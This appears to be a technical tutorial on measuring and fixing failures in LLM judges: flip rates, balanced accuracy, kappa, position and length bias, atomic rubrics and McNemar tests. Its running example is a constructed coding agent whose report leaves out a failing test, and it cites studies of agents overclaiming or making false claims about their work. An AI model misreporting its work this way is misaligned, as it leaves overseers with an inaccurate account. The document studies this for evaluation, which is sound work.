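# Matching fixes to measured failures in LLM judges: atomic rubrics, cited evidence, tri-state verdicts and order reversal

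## What an LLM judge does and what a stable verdict is

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs, usually those of other language models. Developers use judges when no program can check the answers and paying people to read them all would cost too much. Judges rank models on leaderboards, supply training signals and help decide whether a new version is ready for release. Whether a judge can replace a human grader depends on whether it repeats its verdict and whether that verdict is right, two properties that are easy to confuse.

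### What goes in and what comes out

A judge works only from its prompt, which usually contains the task, the output to grade and a rubric (a written list of criteria). Some prompts also include a reference answer, a log of what the graded model did, or examples of earlier gradings. The practitioner guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* includes a complete prompt for judging database queries. That prompt contains a description of the query language, guidelines, three graded examples with written critiques, and then the new query, with an instruction to write the critique before the verdict.

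*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) treats each judgment as a random draw that depends on the question, the responses, the prompt template and the settings. The settings are the judge model, the order of the responses and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Even when all of these stay the same, the next judgment may differ.

Verdicts come in three common formats. The first is a score. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) asked two models for a whole number from 0 to 100. The second is a pass or fail for each criterion. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) used ten-line checklists with a yes or no for every line. The third is a choice between two outputs, often with a tie allowed.

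Scoring two answers and choosing between them can give conflicting results. Yagubyan had two LLM judges assess 29 pairs of good answers, fifty times in each format. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other, but both judges kept picking winners when asked to choose.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the evaluation. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment, an analytic rubric gives a separate score for each dimension of quality, and an atomic rubric gives a yes or no on each minimal statement. The survey also separates judging a final output from judging the steps that led to it, which matters a good deal when the graded model is an agent that acts before it reports.

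### A coding agent and its report

Consider a constructed case. A developer asks a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, to fix a rounding bug in a billing program. The agent edits the rounding function and runs the test suite: 41 tests pass and one, on refunds, fails. It asks whether it may delete an outdated backup file, gets a yes, and deletes it. It changes nothing outside the billing directory. Then it writes its report:

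> I fixed the rounding bug and ran the test suite. With your approval I removed an outdated backup file. All changes are inside the billing directory.

Every sentence is true, but the failing test is missing. The work passes only if it meets all four of the rubric's criteria.

| Criterion | What the log and report show | Reference label |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran the tests | One run of the suite, 42 tests | Pass |
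| The agent disclosed any failing tests | One failure in the log, none in the report | Fail |
| The agent asked before deleting files | A question and a yes before the deletion | Pass |
| The agent stayed inside its directory | Every edit is in the billing directory | Pass |

Simple rules can supply some of these labels. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, counts an agent as having run tests if it called a test runner or ran a Python assertion script that writes no repository file. It counts the run as failed if the runner's summary shows failures. Labeling disclosure takes more work because someone has to compare the log with the report.

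A judge now receives the task, the log, the report and all four criteria in a single prompt that asks for one verdict. It returns: "Pass. The agent fixed the bug, ran the tests, asked before deleting a file and kept to its directory." This is a false pass, meaning a pass where the reference label is fail. The explanation covers only three of the four criteria, and the one-word verdict doesn't show that one is missing.

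Reports like this are common. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files. In runs where the agent had not opened every file, it claimed a complete review in 52.8% of final responses and did not mention the unopened files in another 27.5%.

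It is less clear how easily such reports mislead judges. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five judge models, now rather old, on customer-service agents that sometimes announced refunds or bookings they had never made. Judges rated conversations containing confident claims of completion as more complete, whatever had actually happened, but this is a correlation. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) randomised whether judges saw a code patch alone or with the agent's own closing message. For patches that failed their tests, the message changed the acceptance rate by between −1.47 and +0.61 percentage points across three judges, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. The randomised result is better evidence about cause, at least for code patches, and it gives no reason to think the closing message causes false passes.

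### Stable and wrong

Stability is how often a judge repeats its verdict when it is rerun, when two answers are shown in the other order, or when the prompt is reworded, none of which should affect the verdict. A change of verdict in any of these cases is a flip. Accuracy is how often the verdict matches a trusted label. Stability is easier to report than accuracy because measuring it takes only a second run and no labels.

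Suppose three judges each assess the billing report five times on the disclosure criterion, where the correct verdict is fail.

| Judge | Verdicts in five runs | Pairs of runs that disagree | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass, pass, pass, pass, pass | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| B | fail, fail, fail, fail, fail | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| C | fail, fail, pass, fail, fail | 4 of 10 | 4 of 5 |

Judge A is perfectly stable and always wrong. Anyone choosing between A and C on stability alone would pick A.

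Real judges come close to this. In Tiwari's experiment, LLaMA-3-8B gave 97.3% of 300 responses the same score in all three runs. But its scores correlated with the average human rating at only 0.275 (1 would be a perfect linear match) and were 23 points too high on average. The nine human raters agreed closely with one another, so disagreement among them cannot explain the mismatch. The judges were small and the graded responses came from a very weak model, so the exact figures may not apply to other judges and responses.

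An LLM judge can also be consistent without being accurate. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges, including frontier models of early 2026. Among the judges they reran, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, at 0.992, where 1 is perfect repetition. But its agreement with the labels on JudgeBench, a set of items with objectively correct answers, was the third lowest, with a Cohen's kappa (defined below) of 0.289. Gemini 3.1 Pro had slightly lower test-retest reliability, about 0.98, but a kappa of 0.841.

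### Measuring stability: the rerun flip rate

To measure flips, run the judge several times on the same item and compare every pair of runs:

*flip rate of an item = pairs of runs with different verdicts ÷ all pairs of runs*

Five runs make ten pairs. Judge C's single pass differs from each of its four fails, so four of the ten pairs disagree and its flip rate on this item is 40%. A judge's overall flip rate is the average of its flip rates across items. If a judge passes an item with probability *p* on each independent run, its expected flip rate on that item is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when *p* is 0.9 and 50% when *p* is 0.5.

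Definitions of flip rate vary, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. Yagubyan uses the share of runs that depart from the majority verdict, which for judge C would be 20%. Ayyagari (2026) uses the pairwise formula in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, a study of judges held to one model version at temperature zero. Many users expect these settings to make verdicts repeatable, but verdicts still varied. Over ten runs on the Arena-Hard benchmark, where judges choose between two answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 0.13% and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of 4.9%. On the items where Gemini's verdict ever changed, about 40% of run pairs disagreed, which implies that its verdict changed on roughly one item in eight and was constant on the rest.

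A stable overall score can hide unstable individual verdicts. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran GPT-4.1 on 500 Arena-Hard prompts with nothing changed. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, while 21.2% of the individual outcomes (win, tie or loss) changed. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled. The overall score may be stable enough for ranking two models, but a team that acts on single verdicts, for instance to block a release, is relying on much noisier results than the total suggests.

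Yorke also tried a version of the prompt that asked for a bare label without reasoning and dropped several other instructions. Outcomes changed between runs on only 5.6% of prompts, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The judge became more repeatable partly by calling more ties. The experiment did not compare verdicts with correct answers, so it did not measure whether the judge also became more accurate.

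### Measuring accuracy when most items pass

Raw agreement, the share of verdicts that match the reference labels, is an unreliable measure of accuracy when one label dominates. Suppose that out of 100 agent reports, 90 deserve a pass on disclosure and 10 deserve a fail. One judge passes all 100. A second, more selective judge passes 81 of the 90 good reports and fails 6 of the 10 bad ones.

| | Judge that passes everything | Selective judge |
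|---|---|---|
| Good reports passed | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Bad reports failed | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 87% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.41 |

On raw agreement the judge that never catches anything comes out ahead. Its 90% is just the share of good reports in the set.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving each class equal weight:

*balanced accuracy = (share of good items passed + share of bad items failed) ÷ 2*

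For the selective judge, that is (0.90 + 0.60) ÷ 2 = 0.75. A judge that ignores the content scores 0.5 on average, whatever the mix of labels.

Cohen's kappa takes another route and removes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them passes an item:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

The labels pass 90% of reports and the selective judge passes 85%. By chance, they would both pass 0.90 × 0.85 of the reports and both fail 0.10 × 0.15, for a chance agreement of 0.78. Their observed agreement is 0.87, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78), or 0.41. For the judge that passes everything, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.90, so kappa is zero.

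Kappa still depends on the mix of labels. If the selective judge grades 50 good and 50 bad reports, and passes the same share of each kind as before, kappa rises to 0.50 while balanced accuracy stays at 0.75. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object to kappa partly for this reason, and partly because it measures consistency between two raters when the aim is to match a known truth. Their argument for balanced accuracy starts from the fact that judges are often used to compare models. The selective judge passes 90% of good reports and 40% of bad ones, so if one agent's share of good reports is 10 percentage points higher than another's, the measured gap is only (0.90 − 0.40) × 10, or 5 points. Balanced accuracy rescales that factor of 0.50 to (1 + 0.50) / 2, or 0.75.

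The choice of measure can change which judge a team picks. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 items contained violations. A judge that caught 76% of the violations had lower raw accuracy than one that caught 57% (0.85 against 0.90) but higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). The problem mostly disappears when the classes are about equal in size. The query judge in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* was tested on such data, so the guide's figure of over 90% raw agreement is informative.

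Balanced accuracy can also mislead. With only ten bad reports, changing the verdict on one of them moves it by five points. It also counts a false pass and a false fail as equally serious, and it doesn't show which of them a judge makes. Zhu's judge erred on 4.72% of checklist verdicts overall, but it accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all its mistakes made answers look better than they were. Anyone using a judge as a gate needs both error rates as well as the summary figure.

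### Six ways a judge fails

Flips and wrong verdicts have different causes. A judge may suffer from several at once, and separating them takes purpose-built probes.

- Missed conditions: the judge overlooks part of the rubric, as the single-prompt judge overlooked disclosure.
- Unsupported passes: the judge passes a criterion although nothing in the material it received shows that the criterion holds.
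- Threshold flips: an output lies so close to the pass mark that ordinary variation between runs carries it across.
- Position bias: the judge favours an answer because of where it appears, for example first of two.
- Style reward: length, formatting or a confident tone earns credit that the substance does not deserve.
- Malformed output: the judge returns text from which the evaluation program cannot read a verdict.

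## Finding out which failure a judge has

A false pass can have several causes, each with a different fix. For example, splitting a rubric into smaller criteria doesn't help a judge that already considers every criterion but passes some without evidence. Five steps narrow down the cause.

1. Count the replies that contain no readable verdict, and set them aside.
2. Label a sample of outputs by hand, one criterion at a time.
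3. Run the judge on the sample and split its errors into false passes and false fails.
4. Rerun the judge on unchanged items. The flip rate on these reruns is the noise floor.
5. Change one thing at a time (the order, the length, the wording, a condition, the evidence) and compare the effect with the noise floor.

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) follows a similar order. It scored verdicts only from models that produced readable output, then tested different prompts only on those that gave correct verdicts.

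### Labeling a sample and sorting the errors

RuVerBench, a benchmark for judges, is a good example to follow for the labeling step. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 pairs of an output and a single criterion, each with a human label for whether the output meets the criterion. The outputs are research reports in 1,615 pairs, averaging about 7,100 tokens, and transcripts of coding agents in the other 843, averaging 49,400. The criteria came from existing benchmarks, and the team removed any that depended on taste or missing information, or that combined several independent conditions. Two groups labeled every pair separately, agreed on 90.4% of them (a kappa of 0.808) and rechecked the rest. The work took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per pair.

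Several of their labeling rules are worth copying. A pass requires positive evidence, not just the absence of a visible violation. A plan to do something doesn't count as evidence that the agent did it. When the material isn't enough to decide whether a criterion is met, the annotator flags the pair instead of guessing.

The sample also needs more than the ten fails in the previous section's example. Even RuVerBench has only 145 fails in its 843 coding pairs, an average of about 36 for each of the four categories of criteria.

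Peng and colleagues tested 18 judges with one criterion per call because putting several criteria in one call lowered accuracy on the coding transcripts. The scores below are balanced accuracies, averaged over the categories.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding-agent transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
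| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.3 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judges, all from the first half of 2026, are about as accurate as a single human annotator, although the human figures are inflated because the final labels were based on the annotators' own labels. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is only two points behind GPT-5.4 on reports but almost 19 points behind on transcripts, so a test on short reports would be a poor guide to its accuracy on long agent logs. The hand-labeled sample should resemble the material the judge will grade.

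The team read the frontier judges' errors and found two main types. In partial satisfaction, the judge accepts incomplete evidence as if it met the whole criterion. For example, one criterion required a table row to include a study's title, its F-test and its treatment of industry diversification, and Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. In requirement expansion, the judge adds a demand that the criterion does not contain. One answer described a GitHub filter for code that matches public code, and Claude Opus 4.7 failed the answer because it never called the filter a necessary mitigation measure. Separating false passes from false fails is a useful first step because partial satisfaction produces false passes and requirement expansion produces false fails.

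Whether a judge is too strict or too permissive depends on the judge and the material. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding transcripts, where it often treated optional conditions as mandatory, and more permissive on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was the reverse. The error sets of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on average for reports and 20.6% for transcripts. That is still more than independent errors would produce at these rates, so some pairs are hard for all three judges, but most errors are unique to a single judge. A team that changes its judge model therefore has to repeat the diagnosis. It also has to retest its remedies, because stricter prompts and majority votes helped some judges in this study and hurt others.

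### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor should be measured with the settings the judge will run with. Yagubyan found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. On one of the 29 questions, GPT-4.1-mini still had a flip rate of 50%. Caching can also make the judge look more stable than it is, because the provider may return a stored reply instead of generating a new one. Ayyagari did not bypass caching and therefore treats the measured flip rates as lower bounds.

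Ayyagari also splits the flip rate into two parts:

*flip rate = share of items whose verdict ever changes × average flip rate on those items*

In a pilot on 50 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict between runs on 20% of items, and 32.2% of run pairs on those items disagreed, for an overall disagreement rate of 6.4%. In a second pilot, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on only 7.5% of items, but 38% of run pairs on those items disagreed, for an overall rate of 2.9%. Knowing both the share of items that change and how often runs disagree on them helps a team choose a remedy. If the instability is confined to a small group of close calls, the team can send those to a person or judge them repeatedly. If it is spread over many items, it makes more sense to examine the prompt or the model. The share of items that ever change grows with the number of runs, so a fair comparison of two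 judges requires the same number of runs for each.

### Changing one thing at a time

Some changes should leave the verdict alone and others should change it. For the billing report from the previous section, the five probes look like this:

- Order: show the judge two agents' reports, then the same two in the other order. The same report should win.
- Length: add sentences that repeat what the report already contains. No verdict should change.
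- Wording: rephrase the rubric without changing its meaning. No verdict should change.
- A deleted condition: take a report that does disclose its failing test and delete that sentence. The disclosure verdict should go from pass to fail, and the other three should stay.
- Removed evidence: delete the test run from the log, and the mention of it from the report. "The agent ran the tests" should no longer pass.

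Most published tests of judges use only harmless changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also used edits that changed the meaning. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits altered only formatting, tone or the order of clauses, while others altered the claim itself, for instance by deleting the conditions under which an effect had appeared. Three people who did not know which sentence was the edited one decided whether its meaning had changed. Pass marks were set so that every judge kept at least 90% of its verdicts on harmless edits. The judges kept 94.5% of those verdicts on average, but changed only 31.9% of their verdicts when the claim had changed. They changed 37.9% when conditions were deleted and 21.0% when hedges such as "may" were deleted. A test with only harmless edits would have given all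 seven judges high scores and missed this weakness. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, so the gap between the two kinds of edit may be narrower for frontier models.

Length is the hardest of the five to change without also changing the content. Annotators found new claims in 67.4% of the first batch of padded sentences that Chen, Chen and colleagues prepared, because fillers such as "as is well known" are themselves claims. A filter reduced this to 10.9%, but the annotators still disagreed too often about padding, so the researchers dropped it from the results.

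*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested for length bias with two opposite probes. In 50 pairs, one answer was a wordier version of the other with no new facts, so the correct verdict was a tie. In another 25, one answer was a complete response and the other was the same response cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one was the correct choice. All five judges scored between 0.88 and 1.00 accuracy on the cut pairs. On the padded pairs, Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter. The cut pairs are needed to tell whether a judge that resists padding is sensitive to quality or just favors short answers.

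When a wording probe changes a judge's scores, the judge may be reacting to the wording or may simply be noisy. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, separate the two with a statistical model. They add typos, line breaks or synonyms to the judge's prompt, and assume that each output's hidden quality stays the same across versions of the prompt. Their first number measures how much the judge's precision varies between versions, and should be below 0.10. The second is the share of variation in the estimated qualities that reflects real differences instead of measurement error, and should be above 0.7. When GPT-4o-mini rated the factual consistency of summaries, the first number was 0.92 and the second was 0.88. Its ratings were informative but depended heavily on the wording, so the prompt is what needs fixing.

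Choi and colleagues interpret a low second number as a sign of a basic limit of the model, but that is doubtful in at least one case. All seven judges scored 0.53 or less on a yes-or-no rating of whether a dialogue reply was understandable. When every judge fails on the same two-point scale, the scale or the data is a more likely cause than the models.

### A probe for each failure

| Failure | What it looks like | Probe that isolates it | Number to record | Remedy to try |
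|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed condition | A false pass whose explanation skips a criterion | Ask about that criterion alone | Share of false passes that turn into fails | Atomic criteria, judged separately |
| Unsupported pass | A false pass that persists when the judge sees the criterion alone | Remove the evidence behind a correct pass | Share of passes that survive the removal | Cited evidence, with undecided as a third verdict |
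| Threshold flip | Different verdicts on identical input, mostly near the pass mark | Rerun unchanged items | Flip rate, near the pass mark and away from it | Repeated judgments, or a band around the pass mark |
| Position bias | The same slot wins in both orders | Swap the two outputs | Order disagreement minus the flip rate, and which slot gains | Judging both orders |
| Style reward | The longer or better formatted output wins on equal content | Pad or reformat one output, and cut another as a check | Share of verdicts that move towards the longer or formatted version | Separating presentation from substance |
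| Malformed output | No readable verdict | Count unreadable replies before any retry or default | Share of replies without a verdict | A fixed output schema, retries, an error state |

### Failures that look alike

The false pass on the billing report looks like a missed condition, because the explanation never mentions disclosure. That is weak evidence, since an explanation can leave out something that influenced the verdict. Asking the judge about disclosure alone is a better test. If it now fails the report, it missed the condition when it had four criteria to assess, and separate criteria should help.

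If the judge still passes the report, smaller criteria won't fix the problem. The judge may be accepting "ran the test suite" as good enough, which is an unsupported pass, or it may be misreading the criterion, for instance by assuming that only tests broken by the agent's own edit count. Asking it to quote the sentence that discloses the failure helps distinguish the two. The report contains no such sentence, so a judge that quotes something irrelevant or invents a quotation has passed the report without support. A judge that replies that no disclosure was necessary has misread the criterion, which then needs clearer wording. Each question needs several runs, since one changed verdict may be an ordinary flip.

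Threshold flips can also look like position bias, because swapping the order means running the judge again. If a judge has no position bias and a flip rate of 8%, its verdicts will still differ on about 8% of swap pairs. Position bias shows up as a rate of disagreement above that, or as changes that mostly favour one slot.

Conversely, a low flip rate doesn't prove that a judge has no position bias. A preference for one slot repeats from run to run just as a correct verdict does, so only swapping the order of the answers reveals it. Norman and colleagues studied 21 judges and measured position bias as how far the first slot's share of wins was from 50%, counting both orders. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability but a position bias of 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

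Malformed output can look like poor judgment in an accuracy score. RuVerBench assigns a random label to any reply that stays unreadable. Under that rule, a judge that is right on 90% of its readable replies but returns 10% unreadable ones would score about 86% (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50), and nobody could tell from the score that formatting caused the loss. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24% of one judge's replies had no readable verdict because they hit the length limit first.

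### What 21 judges showed about validation

Norman and colleagues ran about 541,000 judgments on JudgeBench, MT-Bench (human preferences between chat answers) and RewardBench (pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer). Results on one benchmark often didn't hold on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The share of its verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped was 7.7% on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench, and the median judge's share rose from 9% to 17%. A swap test on easy items can therefore understate how often verdicts change on hard ones.

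Correlating verdicts with length across natural answers can miss a length preference that controlled pairs expose, because natural answers also differ in many other ways. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges showed almost no correlation between verdicts and length differences (below 0.011). Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, still strongly preferred the padded answers in Soumik's controlled pairs.

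The study's best-known result deserves some caution. On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, which Norman and colleagues attribute to chance agreement. With three equally common labels, however, chance agreement is about one third, so raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Their raw figure leaves out the items that people labeled as ties, which probably explains much of the difference.

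They recommend a minimum protocol for anyone deploying a judge: kappa alongside raw agreement, both answer orders, at least three uncached reruns at temperature zero, and two benchmarks of different kinds. This would catch an unstable or position-biased judge, but it doesn't test for missed conditions or unsupported passes. A team that grades against a rubric therefore needs to add the deletion tests.

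### Crossing order with wording

Testing answer order and rubric wording separately can miss failures that appear only in combination, such as a judge that favours the first answer only under a strict rubric. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tested five open-weight judges on every combination of two answer orders and three rubric wordings, giving six versions and 30 judgments per item. Under the standard wording, the judge should pick the better answer. Under the strict one, any answer with a material error should lose, and under the evidence-first one, the judge should check factual support before choosing. Comparing the two orders under one wording shows the effect of order, and comparing the wordings in one order shows the effect of wording. The strict rubric shifts the standard somewhat, so not every change in verdict between wordings is a mistake.

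Ba and colleagues used these judgments to estimate, without any labels, which of the panel's majority verdicts were wrong. They combine three signals: how ambiguous the panel's preference is, how badly each judge's confidence fits what the other judges' answers predict, and how much the verdicts shift between versions. Each signal becomes a percentile from 0 to 1, relative to a reference set of items, and the risk score is:

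*risk = 1 − [(1 − ambiguity) × (1 − mismatch) × (1 − sensitivity)]^(1/3)*

One item with percentiles of 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754 gets a risk of 0.794. On LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction-following answers, the majority verdict was wrong on 37.1% of all items and on 23.8% of the half with the lowest risk. The best of four simpler uncertainty measures had an error rate of 26.5% on its lowest-risk half, so the advantage is modest, and each test set had only 83 items.

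The method is most useful when the judges on a panel agree. On one item from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chat answers, every judge chose the same answer, but the human label favoured the other. Nothing in the vote counts suggested a problem, but the judges' sensitivity to answer order was at the very top of the reference range. But the risk score combines order and wording into one signal, so it can flag items for review but not identify the failure. The results for the six versions should be kept separate for diagnosis.

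### Testing a remedy on the same items

Once a probe points to a remedy, the old and new versions of the judge should grade the same labeled items. An item that only the new version gets right is a fix, and an item that only the old version gets right is a break. McNemar's test checks whether the split between fixes and breaks is more lopsided than coin tosses would produce. It excludes items that both versions get right or both get wrong.

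Suppose a team has 50 agent reports that should pass on disclosure and 50 that should fail. The old prompt covers all four criteria at once, and the new one covers only disclosure.

| | Both right | Fixes | Breaks | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bad reports | 29 | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| 50 good reports | 41 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| All 100 | 70 | 9 | 5 | 16 |

False passes fall from 20 to 13. If the new prompt made no difference, each of the nine changed verdicts on bad reports would be equally likely to be a fix or a break. The chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to one, in either direction, is:

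*p = 2 × (9 + 1) ÷ 2⁹ = 20 ÷ 512 = 0.039*

The 9 is the number of ways to get exactly eight fixes out of nine, and the 1 is the number of ways to get nine. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses the same eight-to-one split as its worked example. The drop in false passes is significant at the usual 0.05 level, provided the team chose that comparison in advance. Over all 100 reports, the split is nine to five and *p* is 0.42. The new prompt made the judge stricter, which caught more bad reports but also raised false fails from 5 to 8, and the overall figure doesn't show either effect.

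For larger counts there is a shortcut. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact calculation for fewer than 25 fixes and breaks combined, and otherwise an approximation that is significant above 3.84:

*(|fixes − breaks| − 1)² ÷ (fixes + breaks)*

Small samples often cannot show a significant difference. If a change corrects five verdicts and breaks none, *p* is 0.0625, so significance requires at least six changed verdicts, all in the same direction. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared an audio model with human listeners on at most eight clips per condition. Only two of 48 comparisons were significant, and both were eight-to-zero splits. The selective judge in the previous section made four false passes on ten bad reports, so even a remedy that corrected all four could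 not have reached significance. This is a strong reason to include extra bad outputs in the hand-labeled sample.

If you test many remedies, some will look good by luck. Soumik tested four remedies on five judges, using the same 400 MT-Bench items for every combination. Five of the 20 combinations had significant effects when tested individually, and three remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Judging both orders raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels by 4.7 percentage points (*p* = 0.004), but this gain was not significant after the correction. Even with 400 items, the study could not reliably detect effects smaller than four or five points.

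The gain from a remedy also has to exceed the variation between identical runs. Peng and colleagues estimated this variation for judges' overall scores on coding transcripts. The standard deviation ranged from 0.25 points for Seed 2.0 Pro to 1.08 for Qwen3.5-27B. The difference between two runs has a larger standard deviation, about 1.5 points for Qwen3.5-27B (1.08 × √2). If a team runs each version of that judge once, a gain of less than about 3 points may be due to chance.

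Random flips also add to the counts of fixes and breaks, but they add about equally to both, so the test still works. For the 56 to 49 split in Yorke's unchanged rerun of GPT-4.1, the formula above gives 0.34, well below 3.84, and the test correctly finds no effect.

Testing a remedy only on items the judge got wrong can make it look effective when it isn't. Judge C from the previous section gives the right verdict in four runs out of five. Suppose the team sees a wrong run, records the item as an error and tries a new prompt on it. The item will come out right 80% of the time even if the new prompt has no effect. To avoid this, the team can test on the whole sample, or rerun the old prompt on the same errors and credit the new prompt only with fixes beyond those the rerun produces.

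## Missed conditions: breaking the standard into atomic criteria

The judge in the running example passed a billing report that omitted a failing test. If the judge rejects the report when asked to judge only disclosure, the usual fix is an atomic rubric, which requires a separate verdict for each criterion.

### How one verdict loses a condition

To reach a correct overall verdict, a judge has to keep track of every condition, check each one against the output and combine the results. The verdict records only the combined result. *Prosa* (Malaquias et al., 2026), an evaluation of chat models in Brazilian Portuguese, argues that combining many dimensions into one number requires a strong judge, makes scores harder to reproduce and hides the reasons behind them.

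A one-word verdict also hides how the judge combined the criteria. One judge may require all four to hold, while another may assess the work as a whole and let three strengths outweigh an undisclosed failure.

When a judge has to give a separate verdict on each condition, it is easy to see if it has skipped one. For example, if the rubric has a line for disclosure, the judge has to enter a verdict there, and a program can check that no line is empty. The verdict may still be wrong, but a reader can see which condition it concerns.

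### Writing the criteria

1. List every requirement of the task, including the obvious ones.
2. Split any requirement that an output can half meet.
3. Fix the quantifiers (one, every) and the triggers (only if files were deleted).
4. Mark the criteria that are essential.
5. State the rule that combines the verdicts.

The four-criterion rubric for the coding agent does not check whether the agent fixed the bug, so an agent that changed nothing, ran the tests and reported the failing one would pass. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a method for generating rubrics, looks for such gaps in several ways. It breaks the task prompt into single requirements and marks each as covered, partly covered or uncovered. It also has a model write deliberately bad responses that the rubric may overlook, and another response meant to satisfy every criterion. A reviewer model that sees only the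 task and that response then lists its defects or omissions, which become new criteria. A team can do much the same by hand by writing the worst report that would still pass.

The next step is to split criteria that contain more than one condition. "The agent disclosed any failing tests" contains two, that the report admits a failure and that it identifies the failing tests. The developer needs the admission but could manage without the names. Conditions on the same event, however, should stay in one criterion. "The agent ran the full test suite after its last code edit" requires a test run to be both complete and late enough. If these were separate criteria, an agent could meet both by running the whole suite, editing the code again and then rerunning three tests, without ever fully testing the final code.

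The old deletion criterion, "the agent asked before deleting files", would pass an agent that asked, got a no and deleted the file anyway. It also leaves open what verdict an agent deserves if it deleted nothing. The rewritten rubric fixes both problems:

| Criterion | Applies | Essential | Label for the billing report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rounding function now returns the amounts given in the bug report | Always | Yes | Pass |
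| The agent ran the full test suite after its last code edit | Always | Yes | Pass |
| The final report says that at least one test failed | If a test failed in the last full run | Yes | Fail |
| The final report names every failing test | If a test failed in the last full run | No | Fail |
| The user approved each deletion before it happened | If the agent deleted a file | Yes | Pass |
| Every file the agent created, changed or deleted is in the billing directory | Always | Yes | Pass |

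The work passes if it meets every essential criterion that applies. The billing report therefore fails, and the third line gives the reason. If the team also wants a score, a criterion that doesn't apply should drop out of both the points earned and the points available, or an agent that deletes nothing will gain or lose credit for it. (A criterion that applies but that the judge cannot settle needs a verdict of its own.)

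Tkachenko and colleagues show the judge one response and one criterion without the original prompt, so each criterion has to make sense alone and cannot refer to another. Verdicts are also easier to combine when all criteria are phrased in the same direction. In the default prompt of *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric grading, "MET" means that the thing described is present, whether it is a desired trait or an error. A program that combines the verdicts therefore has to track which criteria describe errors.

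Models can also answer opposite questions inconsistently. A model that says yes to "do you approve?" should say no to "do you oppose?", but *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports that language models often don't. Huang studied moral questions, so it is unclear how large the problem is for concrete criteria. This is easy to test with reversed pairs, such as "Does this seem fine?" and "Does this seem problematic?" from *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026).

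### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

Much of the work on decomposition splits the answer instead of the standard. For example, FActScore (Min et al., 2023) breaks long generated texts into atomic facts and checks each one against a knowledge source.

This approach would not have caught the omission in the billing report, because it checks only the claims an answer makes, and every claim in the report is true.

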